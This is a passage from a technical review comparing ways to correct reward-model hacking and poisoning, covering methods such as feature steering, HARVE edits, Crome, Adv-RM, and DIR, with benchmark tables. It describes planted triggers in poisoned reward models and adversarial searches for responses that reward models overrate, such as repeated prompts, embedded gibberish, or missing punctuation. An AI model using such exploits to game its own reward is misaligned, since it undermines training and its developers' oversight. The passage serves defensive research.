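| Added remarks | Harmlessness | 43.9% | 83.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| Planted trigger | Harmlessness | 95.1% | 95.6% | 21.3% | 97.7% |
| Paraphrase | Factual | 32.8% | 83.5% | 67.1% | 98.7% |
| Added remarks | Factual | 29.9% | 81.6% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
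| Planted trigger | Factual | 95.5% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 99.5% |

Residual correction did better in most settings, especially against added remarks. Steering did better against the trigger on harmlessness questions, by 95.1% to 21.3%. The form of the correction may explain this. The trigger is in the prompt, so both responses probably activate its feature to a similar degree. Residual correction, a weighted sum of features, would then add about the same amount to both scores and leave the ranking unchanged. Steering removes the feature in layer 12, before later layers can process it.

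The correction may do well on factual questions because it learned to recognise who wrote an answer. The correct responses were TruthfulQA's reference answers, while two Llama models wrote the wrong ones, so a correction can fix the altered pairs without learning anything about the alteration. Some of these results also rest on few pairs. The paraphrase test on the Beaver-7B model appears to have only 28.

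### How much the choice of features matters

Because accuracy on altered pairs starts at zero, any disturbance of the scores can look like a repair. This is a particular problem for paraphrases, because the researchers stopped rewriting each pair once its ranking reversed. Many pairs therefore probably ended up close to a tie, where a small random change can reverse them again.

As a control, the researchers switched off 200 random features in the poisoned reward model instead of the selected ones. On harmlessness questions, this repaired 34.8% of the errors from paraphrases, compared with 35.4% for the selected features, so choosing the features carefully made almost no difference. It did matter for added remarks (27.0% for random features, 50.4% for selected ones) and mattered most for the trigger (14.1% and 95.1%).

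In the paraphrase test, the model kept 84.8% of its correct rankings with the selected features switched off and 86.7% in the control, with random features switched off. Most of the damage to correct judgements therefore does not depend on which features the edit removes. One likely source is the autoencoder's imperfect copy of h, since steering replaces h with ĥ for every response, even when none of the selected features is active. Adding the edit's change to h itself would avoid this error.

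Steering can also reduce accuracy well beyond the altered pairs. On RewardBench2, it lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%, depending on the data used to choose the features. With residual correction, the model's accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 84.3%. The Llama-based Skywork model lost about six points with steering and less than one with residual correction.

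*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also reports a baseline that uses no autoencoder. The baseline subtracts the average difference between altered and original hidden states from every response's hidden state. It repaired only about a fifth of the errors on harmlessness questions. Probe nulling removes a different amount from each response, so this result does not test it. Subtracting the same vector from every last hidden state would change all scores equally and leave the rankings unchanged. Subtracting it in layer 12 can affect rankings only because the later layers are non-linear.

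A fairer comparison fits the same kind of learned correction to the raw hidden states. This correction repaired 74.9% of the errors that added remarks caused on the poisoned model's harmlessness questions, compared with 92.0% for the version with an autoencoder. For paraphrases, the figures were 18.6% and 26.6%. The autoencoder helps, but a learned correction without one can still provide much of the benefit against added remarks.

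In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) applied learned features to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They labelled steps that were wrong but scored high, then used t-tests to find features whose average activation differed between those steps and all others. For each new step, they set these features to a range of values, calculated the score each time and averaged the scores, giving more weight to values that were common in the data, whereas CIRM uses one typical value. When the adjusted scores guided the search for solutions, average accuracy over three language models and two reward models rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Changing random features had almost no effect on the scores. The causal argument assumes that the chosen features are unrelated to correctness, but the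 t-tests compared wrong steps with a group that included all the correct ones. Some of the features may therefore be real signs of a mistake that a reward model should use.

### What each correction requires in advance

| Correction | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | A countable feature and a constant that suits the reward model |
| Regression | A countable feature and a set of scored responses |
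| CIRM | Countable features and preference pairs for choosing the number of neurons |
| Feature steering | An autoencoder, and original and altered versions of the same responses |
| Residual correction | An autoencoder, and original and altered pairs with known right answers |
| Causal Reward Adjustment | Autoencoders, and solution steps labelled right or wrong |

Countable features are the easiest to start with because a program can measure them in any response. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with a count of headings, lists and bold text in their regression, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. The two features tend to occur together, and the researchers suggest that their method does not handle this overlap.

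Many of HARVE's patterns cannot be measured by counting. A program can count citations or words such as "likely", but the count does not show whether a cited source exists or a caveat is needed. Learned features might capture these distinctions if the reward model represents them, but this approach, like head editing, requires collecting examples of the pattern first.

Using the regression also requires judging how a feature should relate to quality. The method assumes that longer answers are no better or worse on average, which may be reasonable for a broad mix of prompts. If every prompt asks for a brief reply, shorter answers are better, and Huang and colleagues recommend adjusting how much of the estimated length bonus to subtract. The scored responses aren't enough to determine that amount, because they show how strongly the reward model favours length but not how strongly it should.

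## Experiments that retrain the reward model

Retraining can teach a reward model something new, whereas training-free repairs work with what it has already learned. What the model learns from retraining depends on how developers make the training pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response won, so any difference between the two responses could explain the result. Suppose the rejected response contains an invented court case and is also longer than the chosen one. The model can lower its loss by penalising length, citations in general or invented citations, and length is the easiest to detect. If both responses are equally long and cite one case each, but only the chosen response's case exists, penalising length or citations in general no longer lowers the loss.

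Most experiments with altered training data train a new reward model from a general language model, whereas an edit repairs a reward model already in use. These experiments show how much improved data can help, but not whether retraining or editing is the better repair for an existing model. Only fine-tuning an existing reward model is directly comparable to an edit. HARVE's LoRA baselines did this, as did *RewardExplainer* with FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

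### Answers borrowed from other prompts

In 2024, Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues introduced RRM, an early data-augmentation method that needs no new text. It adds training examples that pair a response to the prompt with a random response to a different prompt. The off-topic response is labeled the loser, even if it is long, confident and neatly formatted. Those features therefore become worse predictors of the winner.

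The weakness of off-topic pairs is that they are easy to rank. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model with responses borrowed from other prompts, and the attack failed on all 128 prompts. Pairs that a model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change its weights, so off-topic pairs would teach a finished reward model very little. A new reward model may learn more from them because it can't rank them correctly when training starts.

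Later methods make harder pairs by rewriting answers, searching for a particular model's errors or tampering with the text.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that makes pairs of answers that differ in a quality that should matter. A language model first lists the qualities that should decide a comparison, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. In the resulting causal pairs, an improved version ranks above the original, or the original ranks above a degraded version.

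Rewrites rarely change only one thing. A clearer answer may also be longer, so a causal pair could still teach the model to reward length. Neutral pairs should prevent this. The researchers put the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is of any use there, so clarity should no longer count, but the difference in length remains. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

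−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and reaches 1.55 at a gap of 3.

A reward model could fit the neutral pairs and still be biased towards length, by learning to score all off-topic answers equally low while favouring longer answers that are on topic. Retraining changes the backbone, so it could produce hidden states that encode length only when the answer is relevant.

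The neutral pairs seem to help, though, since models trained only on causal pairs did worse than every version with ties. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and between the winning answer and a version of the losing one rewritten to match its content. Ties made by swapping in an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. The researchers' explanation is that rewriting an answer's style can accidentally change its content, whereas swapping the question leaves the answers unchanged.

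They also remove augmented pairs that a plain reward model already ranks correctly and confidently. HARVE uses only fooled pairs for a similar purpose, but this restriction also prevents its edit from reversing correct preferences.

The experiments use UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and rewrites generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models. "Plain" means training on the original pairs alone.

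| Base model | Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Plain | 79.14% | 97.26% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | RRM | 83.46% | 97.21% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Crome | 85.46% | 96.28% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 72.73% | 97.21% | 46.27% | 68.04% | 79.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RRM | 78.20% | 98.04% | 59.65% | 72.43% | 82.66% |
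| Qwen2.5-7B | Crome | 80.81% | 96.93% | 58.66% | 78.92% | 88.71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain | 65.52% | 94.27% | 38.27% | 50.20% | 79.34% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RRM | 66.95% | 94.97% | 49.34% | 50.07% | 73.42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Crome | 72.45% | 92.74% | 53.62% | 60.00% | 83.45% |

Crome has the highest average for all three base models, but much of its lead over RRM comes from Safety. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, Crome scores 10.9 points higher than RRM on Safety, which adds 2.7 points to its average, more than its whole lead of 2.0 points. Chat Hard is closer to a test of reward hacking, because the shorter answer is correct in about 90% of its pairs. RRM scores higher than Crome on Chat Hard with both larger base models, by 3.3 points and 1.0 point.

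The Safety gain may have little to do with misleading cues. If UltraFeedback contains few examples of unsafe answers, rewrites that make answers less safe would supply them, and the reward model would be learning Gemini's judgement about safety.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the rewriter matters by replacing Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. For this test they used a different kind of reward model, which reads both responses and directly predicts the winner. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. This supports their conclusion that the method works even with a weaker rewriter, but about half the advantage was lost. Adding ordinary pairs labelled by Gemini as a control would have helped separate the value of Gemini's judgement from the value of changing one quality at a time.

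The paper also has a theorem about why causal pairs should work despite many misleading cues. In its simplified setting, every attribute is either present or absent, and each rewrite flips exactly one attribute that matters. The error in the learned reward then depends on the number of misleading attributes only through its logarithm. But the proof assumes that changing an attribute that matters never changes a misleading one. Real rewrites break this assumption, which is why the method includes neutral pairs, so the theorem is weak support for the method in practice.

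### Searching for responses that a reward model overrates

Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech developed Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the errors of a particular reward model. Crome's rewriter does not target such errors, although the filter later favours pairs that expose them.

The search needs two reward models: the target, whose errors the researchers want to find, and a second one as a check. They rescale both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they train a policy, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write responses that earn

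- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T
- R₁ minus a large constant otherwise.

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's. The threshold T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, so a response counts as an attack only if the target scores it above this average. The constant makes missing the threshold worse than any successful attack.

The researchers tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10 and T = 0, a response with R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = −2 earns 20.5, while one with R₁ = 3 and R₂ = −0.5 earns 8. Once a response clears the threshold, the policy gains most by making the second model's score as low as possible. This keeps the search away from good answers that one model merely scores higher than the other does.

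Both the weighting and the threshold mattered. In a synthetic test, a third reward model stood in for human judgement, and an attack succeeded if the target scored a response above average while the third model scored it far below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. Weighting the two reward models equally reduced this to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

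The researchers collect the responses that the policy writes during training and keep those for which R₁ is above T and R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Each one becomes the rejected response in a pair. The chosen response is an ordinary answer that the target scores above average for that prompt, but below the rejected one. So whenever the label is right, the target ranks the pair wrongly.

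The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch on the mixture. In the next round, they attack the new model and add the responses they find to the data. After two rounds, the attack no longer works. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a correct ranking of the old adversarial responses, because each round searches for errors in the latest model.

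Policies did best when the reward model they were trained against had learned from about 1,000 adversarial pairs. The researchers suspect that using more pairs leads to overfitting because the responses resemble each other.

### Are the rejected responses really worse?

No human labels Adv-RM's pairs, so each label relies on the second reward model being right where the target model is wrong. If both models overrate a response, the search does not select it. If only the second model is wrong, the pair trains the new reward model to reject a good answer.

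The filter reduces this risk by keeping only extreme disagreements. In the synthetic test, the disagreement R₁ − λR₂ had almost no correlation with the reference model's score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial ones. Penalising every small disagreement would therefore mostly add noise.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three published reward models and asked people and language models to judge the results. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response.

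| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of an overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

For the largest model, people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks. Some of these may have been ties, since people could also mark two responses as similar in quality. Each method had only 50 examples. The low figure for Llama 405B in the second row is probably due more to the judge than to the attack, since language models can overlook the same flaws as reward models.

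Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward was the reference for quality in the synthetic test and the second reward model in the attacks on the other two published models. Because it can itself give high scores to text containing gibberish, the synthetic success rates and the search can both miss such text.

The researchers used the three published models only as targets and retrained new 8-billion-parameter reward models, built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Adv-RM raised the average RewardBench score from 83.29% to 83.99%. Chat Hard rose from 61.18% to 64.04% and Reasoning from 89.38% to 90.70%, while Chat fell by 1.1 points and Safety by 0.3. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoints to keep, so it is not an independent test. At best, these results show that learning to reject strange responses does little harm to ordinary judgement. The evidence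 in favour of Adv-RM comes from its resistance to attack and from the results of training a policy against the reward model.

### Tampering with the text

A cheaper way to make adversarial examples is to damage existing responses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compare five forms of training on reward models and on two kinds of search model:

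- Rudimentary training inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words.
- HotFlip training uses the model's own gradients to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score.
- Injection training inserts an unrelated sentence.
- Training with projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves the words alone and shifts their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss.
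- Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

For the first three, the researchers compare each response with a damaged copy of itself and add the penalty

w · max(0, r(damaged) − r(original))²,

where w sets its weight. The penalty is positive only if the damage raises the score. It falls to zero once the copy scores no higher than the original. Adv-RM's pairs work differently, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the rejected response further down even after the model ranks the pair correctly. That resembles an edit strength above 1, whereas the penalty stops at indifference.

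The main comparison used reward models trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and a Skywork preference collection. The combined version used rudimentary, HotFlip, injection and PGD training. Tamber and colleagues left out paraphrasing because it gave little protection.

To test the first two kinds of damage, they edited a rejected response for up to 512 rounds, looking for a version that outscored the chosen one. For injection, they counted how often adding an unrelated sentence to a chosen response raised its score. In the table, accuracy is the average over RewardBench 2 and a benchmark of human preferences, and loss is measured on held-out pairs from the training datasets.

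| Training | Success of the matching attack, without and with training | Held-out loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 0.184 | 63.3% |
| Rudimentary | 93.3% → 67.0% | 0.174 | 63.0% |
| HotFlip | 95.3% → 68.3% | 0.176 | 63.2% |
| Injection | 2.33% → 0.03% | 0.173 | 63.4% |
| PGD | No matching attack | 0.174 | 63.3% |
| Paraphrase | No matching attack | 0.171 | 62.7% |
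| Combined | Rudimentary 62.7%, HotFlip 64.7%, injection 0.03% | 0.177 | 62.9% |

Every form of training lowered the held-out loss, but the researchers had chosen the training strength partly based on that loss. Accuracy hardly changed, and the version with the lowest loss had the lowest accuracy. Tamber and colleagues say adversarial training often improves a model's performance on its main task as well as its robustness. That fairly describes their search models, but among the reward models, only injection training raised accuracy, by 0.1 points, and the combined version lowered it by 0.4 points.

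The benefit is therefore resistance to tampering. It is only partial, because the search still succeeded against the combined model on nearly two-thirds of the responses. The kinds of damage also limit what the model can learn. Inserted sentences and garbled words are very different from a fluent answer that cites an invented statute, so a reward model can learn to ignore them without learning to detect the invented statute.

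### Changing the objective

Another group of methods keeps the original pairs and changes the training objective, usually to keep information about a bias out of the hidden state. DIR, a method that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. For length, the classifier looks at the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses and predicts whether the chosen one is longer. The reward model minimises

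preference loss + λ × debiasing loss,

where the debiasing loss is an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the length label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict the other, including through non-linear relationships that a linear head could not use anyway.

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. DIR modestly lowered the correlation between length and score on RM-Bench, from 0.533 with plain training to 0.468. Huang and colleagues' regression, which involves no training, removed nearly all of the average rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench. The benchmarks and measures differ, and a correlation of zero is not always desirable, but a calibration that targets the correlation directly clearly removes more of it.

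The plain model's bias is also surprising because the chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the Bradley–Terry objective. The starting language model may also have contributed, as may differences between prompts, which a correlation across the whole benchmark does not control for.

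DIR did much better against a bias that the researchers planted. They added training examples that falsely labelled an answer in bold as better than the same answer in plain text, and did the same for lists. Without DIR, the reward model scored bold text higher in 89.0% of test pairs and lists higher in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% expected if formatting had no effect.

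In a further test, one response in 40% of the training pairs, usually the chosen one, began with "Yes, you are right." DIR with penalties for both length and sycophancy raised accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench from 39.88% to 46.85% and lowered it on the Easy part from 89.04% to 87.96%. The 7.0-point gain on Hard is close to the average gain from SteerRM, which needs no retraining, although the models and training data have little in common.

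CARD, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025), separates good information from bad before training a reward model. It trains an autoencoder that splits its representation of a text into two parts, one of which must be statistically independent of a marker for the bias, such as the presence of a flattering phrase. A small reward model then learns from that part alone. The researchers prove that the method can in principle recover all the information that is independent of the marker, if the marker influences everything else richly enough.

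The guarantee has a drawback, because CARD also discards any real sign of quality that depends on the marker. In the sycophancy test, the flattering phrase mostly accompanied correct answers during training, so correctness was related to the marker, which may be one reason accuracy stayed low. Across test sets with different mixtures of flattery, CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a plain model. In a test with shoe reviews, where colour went with praise and size with complaints during training, the figures were 60% and 31%. Random scoring got 49% in both tests. The reward models used BERT, a small and old language model, so these tests demonstrate the idea, not a usable reward model.

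Both DIR and CARD, as tested, need someone to name the bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the hidden state according to what predicts human preferences. The reward head takes only one part as input, and training removes from the other part any information that would help an adversary predict the preferred response. This objective alone does not determine which part will contain a misleading cue, because a cue such as length can count as useful information if it predicts the preferences in the training data. The method therefore also limits how much information the reward head's part can hold, in the hope that cues of little use drop out.

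### Comparisons with training-free repairs

Li and colleagues compare DIR with a training-free repair, the fixed length penalty. They compare only the resulting policies, not the accuracy of the reward models, and DIR's policies perform better. However, the penalty is a weak baseline because its constant came from earlier work, and no single constant suits every reward model.

One of the baselines in Bukharin et al. averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement. It is a borderline case because it leaves each model's weights unchanged but requires training all of the models first. Again, the comparison covers only the resulting policies. In their main experiments, Srivastava et al., Tamber et al. and Ng et al. compare their reward models only with other trained ones, except that Ng et al. also include a random baseline.

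Developers could fine-tune an existing reward model on this data instead of training a new one. They could mix Adv-RM's pairs with general preference pairs, as in HARVE's baselines. Tamber and colleagues' penalty for damaged copies would be even easier to reuse, since it needs responses but no preference labels. Developers would still need some ordinary pairs, because a model could also satisfy the penalty by giving every response the same score.

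The same data could also be used to edit the reward head. Crome pairs answers with degraded versions that differ mainly in one quality, much like HARVE's gold and hacked responses, and Adv-RM finds responses that fool a particular reward model. A researcher could train one plain reward model, estimate hacking directions from either set of pairs, and compare the edited head with a model fine-tuned on the same examples. An edit may be enough to correct for simple flaws such as missing punctuation. Factual errors would be harder to correct for, since the last hidden state may not encode them.

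## Do repairs reach hacking patterns they were not built from?

Developers can collect examples only of the hacking patterns they know about, so a repair is much more useful if it also works on patterns they don't know about. HARVE allows a direct check of this because each of its edits uses three or four of the 13 patterns in RewardHackBench, and the test set covers all 13.

### HARVE on the patterns it left out

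On non-target patterns, the unmodified reward models average 79.9%, the edited ones 80.9% and the 5:1 fine-tuned ones 82.1%. The edit therefore adds one point on these patterns, compared with 24.0 on its targets. In Liu and colleagues' tabulated results, three of the eight models lose 0.4 to 1.9 points.

The average covers very different groups of patterns, so the table below separates the legal patterns from those in LLMBar. The LLMBar patterns are either Off-Topic (neighbor drift and instruction drift) or Style (confident errors, subtle errors and crafted distractors). The legal averages come from converting the published percentages back into numbers of pairs.

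| Non-target patterns | Unmodified | Fine-tuned 5:1 | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90.5% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| Off-Topic | 66.8% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Style | 79.8% | 81.0% | 78.7% |

Fine-tuning has an advantage in the first row because its training data included pairs from every legal pattern. Compared with the unmodified models, which don't have this advantage, the edit lowered the average by 1.3 points.

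The edit strength probably explains the losses on non-target patterns. In their style experiment, Liu and colleagues apparently removed the hacking directions at α = 1. All eight models improved on the non-target patterns, which seem to include only the legal ones, by 2.1 points on average. At the strengths used for the main results, RM-Mistral (α = 2.50) lost 5.9 points on these patterns and FsfairX (α = 1.75) lost 4.4. Across the eight models, going beyond α = 1 raised scores on the target patterns by about 7 points and lowered scores on the other legal patterns by about 3.

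A reversed preference could easily do this kind of damage. Hedge stripping was a target for every model, so a strong edit makes the model reward cautious wording. This could raise the score of a response that replaces the answer with legal disclaimers, which is another of the legal patterns. This explanation is a guess, because Liu and colleagues report HARVE's results by category rather than by individual pattern.

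### Patterns that neither repair had seen

The LLMBar pairs make a fairer comparison, since neither HARVE nor the fine-tuning baselines used any of them.

| Reward model | Off-Topic: unmodified | Off-Topic: 5:1 | Off-Topic: HARVE | Style: unmodified | Style: 5:1 | Style: HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 52.2% | 57.5% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 52.2% | 54.0% | 55.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
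| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 79.8% | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 81.4% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 47.3% | 57.5% | 65.5% | 71.5% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 53.5% | 58.4% | 62.4% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 92.0% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 85.5% | 79.8% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 66.8% | 66.8% | 63.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 83.4% |

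On Off-Topic, HARVE beats fine-tuning for six of the eight models. On Style, fine-tuning beats HARVE for six, and HARVE scores below the unmodified model for four. Over all 419 LLMBar pairs, the unmodified models average 72.8%, fine-tuning 74.8% and HARVE 75.4%. HARVE leads fine-tuning by only 0.6 points on LLMBar, compared with 16.6 points on the target patterns.

The edit helped the models that initially ranked these pairs poorly. Four models ranked fewer than 65% of the pairs correctly before the edit, and between 8 and 45 more pairs correctly after it. The other four started above 75%, and their results ranged from a gain of 2 correct pairs to a loss of 16.

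Some of those losses may come from the edits simply disturbing the head, since a random change there would pull any score towards 50%. That cannot explain gains such as Skywork-V2-Qwen3's rise from 52% to 69% on Off-Topic, well above chance. Its edit must have removed something that also made the model rate off-topic answers higher.

A weaker bias toward polish could explain the gains on neighbor drift, but not the result on Style, where the average fell by 1.1 points. In neighbor drift, the hacked response is a strong answer to a different prompt, so a model that gives less weight to polish should give relatively more weight to whether the answer fits the question. In Style, a polished surface hides the errors, so the same model should improve there too.

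Fine-tuning can also make a reward model worse on patterns it was not trained on. The 3:1 version of RM-Mistral did almost as well as the 5:1 version on the target patterns, but its Style score fell by 6.7 points, while the 5:1 version's rose by 4.7. The 5:1 version had more general pairs and longer training, and either could have preserved its performance on other patterns.

With other training data, retraining can generalize at least as broadly as editing. The published gains from *RewardExplainer*'s retraining imply improvements of roughly 12 points for FsfairX and 16 for RM-Mistral on the LLMBar pairs, compared with 5 and 11 for HARVE. However, the superficial cues in *RewardExplainer*'s training pairs may resemble those in LLMBar more than HARVE's legal flaws do, which would make the transfer easier.

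### RM-Bench

RM-Bench is further from the legal training pairs. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 points on it, but the figures in their table imply a gain of 5.3 points, from 56.4% to 61.7%. Seven of the eight models improved. RM-Mistral gained 20.7 points, and the other seven gained 3.1 on average. Fine-tuning at 5:1 raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

| Domain | Unmodified | HARVE | Largest loss for one model |
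|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 29.6% | 46.2% | 4.4 points (InternLM2, 1.8B) |
| Code | 34.8% | 43.3% | 7.0 points (Skywork-V2-Qwen3) |
| Maths | 49.7% | 52.6% | 7.4 points (GRM-Llama-3.2) |
| Safety (refusals) | 93.9% | 96.0% | 2.5 points (InternLM2, 1.8B) |
| Safety (responses) | 64.6% | 69.6% | 5.5 points (InternLM2, 1.8B) |

Averages can hide large differences between categories and between models. GRM-Llama-3.2 improved by 3.6 points overall, but its chat score rose from 31.8% to 64.3% while its maths score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The average maths gain across models comes almost entirely from RM-Mistral, which rose from 30.9% to 52.9%. Without RM-Mistral, the average change in maths is 0.2 points.

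Liu and colleagues conclude that HARVE captures features of reward hacking that carry over to domains such as code and maths. However, they chose the edit's strength, α, partly by looking at RM-Bench scores, so they had already ruled out strengths that badly hurt those scores. This weakens the claim that the edit leaves general ability intact, though choosing one number per model could hardly produce a 20-point gain from useless directions.

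The larger problem is that the evaluation used only the Hard part of the benchmark, where the plainer answer is correct. A model that stops favouring elaborate answers will score higher there even if it judges the content no better. The chat results seem to fit this explanation, because the unmodified models average 29.6%, far below chance, and the edited ones score close to 50%, which is what indifference to style would produce.

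Only the Easy part would show how much accuracy the edit loses, and HARVE may do worse there, as the length regression did on FsfairX. The overlap between a model's hacking directions and its style direction does not predict how much the model gains. The smaller InternLM2 has the largest overlap (mean cosine 0.65) but gained nothing on RM-Bench, while RM-Mistral has one of the smallest (0.20) and gained the most.

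### What three fooled pairs can teach

Each hacking direction averages 3 to 20 fooled pairs. Filtering for fooled pairs keeps the edit from reversing correct preferences, but it also lets chance affect the direction. A hacked response may win because of the planted flaw or because of a chance difference in that pair, such as a better opening sentence. Keeping only the pairs where the hacked response won favors chance differences that helped it win, so the directions will look more closely aligned with the head than the pattern is on new pairs.

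Legalese padding in the larger InternLM2 is the extreme case. Over all 20 training pairs, the shift has a cosine of −0.495 with the head, so the padding clearly lowers the reward overall. Over the three fooled pairs, the cosine is 0.320. The direction for this pattern therefore reflects three exceptions to how the model usually scores the padding.

Even so, HARVE's edit raised this model's score by 15.2 points on new pairs from the target patterns, so sampling noise evidently does not overwhelm the directions within those patterns. The noise could still do harm elsewhere, and this model also had the largest loss on the LLMBar pairs. But models with few fooled pairs also tend to be stronger and had less to gain, and eight models are too few to separate the two explanations.

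Liu and colleagues measure the filter's effect on the cosines, but not on the gold-preference rate. Comparing edits with and without the filter, on both target and non-target patterns, would show whether the filter helps beyond the training pairs. For GRM-Llama-3.2 and hedge stripping, the filter makes no difference because all 20 training pairs fooled the model.

### Is reward hacking a multidimensional subspace?

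Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model represents hacking in several directions that act together. Their main evidence is the style experiment, but the gold-preference rate can produce that experiment's result even if the directions do not interact.

The success of the edit itself is no evidence for several dimensions either. Suppose P projects onto a hacking subspace of four dimensions, and let u be the single unit vector that points along Pw. Since w·Pw equals the squared length of Pw, the component of w along u is exactly Pw. Therefore

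w − α(w·u)u = w − αPw.

Removing this one direction gives the same head as removing all four dimensions, so every response gets the same score under either edit. The four hacking directions help determine where u points, but no test of the edited model's scores can show whether the researchers removed one direction or four.

The estimated directions span several dimensions, but this doesn't show that the patterns have different true directions. If four patterns shared one true direction, each estimate, averaged over a handful of pairs, would add different noise to it, and the four estimates would still span four dimensions. Liu and colleagues drop a dimension only if its singular value, which measures how much the directions extend along it, is below 10⁻⁶, so their cut-off removes exact duplicates but not noise.

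In the style experiment, removing the style direction affected the reward models differently. It raised GRM-Llama-3.2's target score by 8.6 points but lowered that of the smaller InternLM2 by 15.4. It also lowered the smaller InternLM2's score on non-target patterns by 11.2 points, so the direction seems to carry information about quality in that model. "Style" is also an imprecise name for the direction. Liu and colleagues derived it from comparisons of long and short gold responses, yet a pair's shift along it has a mean correlation of only 0.20 with the pair's difference in length.

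A better test would estimate directions from all but one of the patterns that a model gets wrong, apply the edit, and measure the effect on the pattern left out. If hacking patterns share a direction, the score on that pattern should rise. HARVE's non-target legal patterns are a weak version of this test. HARVE targeted the worst patterns, and the models already ranked about 90% of the remaining legal pairs correctly, which left little to repair. The benchmark contains the pairs for the better test, which would need no training.

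### Moving a probe to another dataset

Fein and colleagues built their length probe from school maths alone, then applied it to RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of task. The table shows the rank correlation between response length and score on that benchmark.

| Reward model | Before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 |
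| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |

For DeBERTa, a direction built from padded maths solutions removed nearly all of the correlation on unrelated tasks. For the other four models, the correlation moved further from zero, and the increase was statistically significant for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

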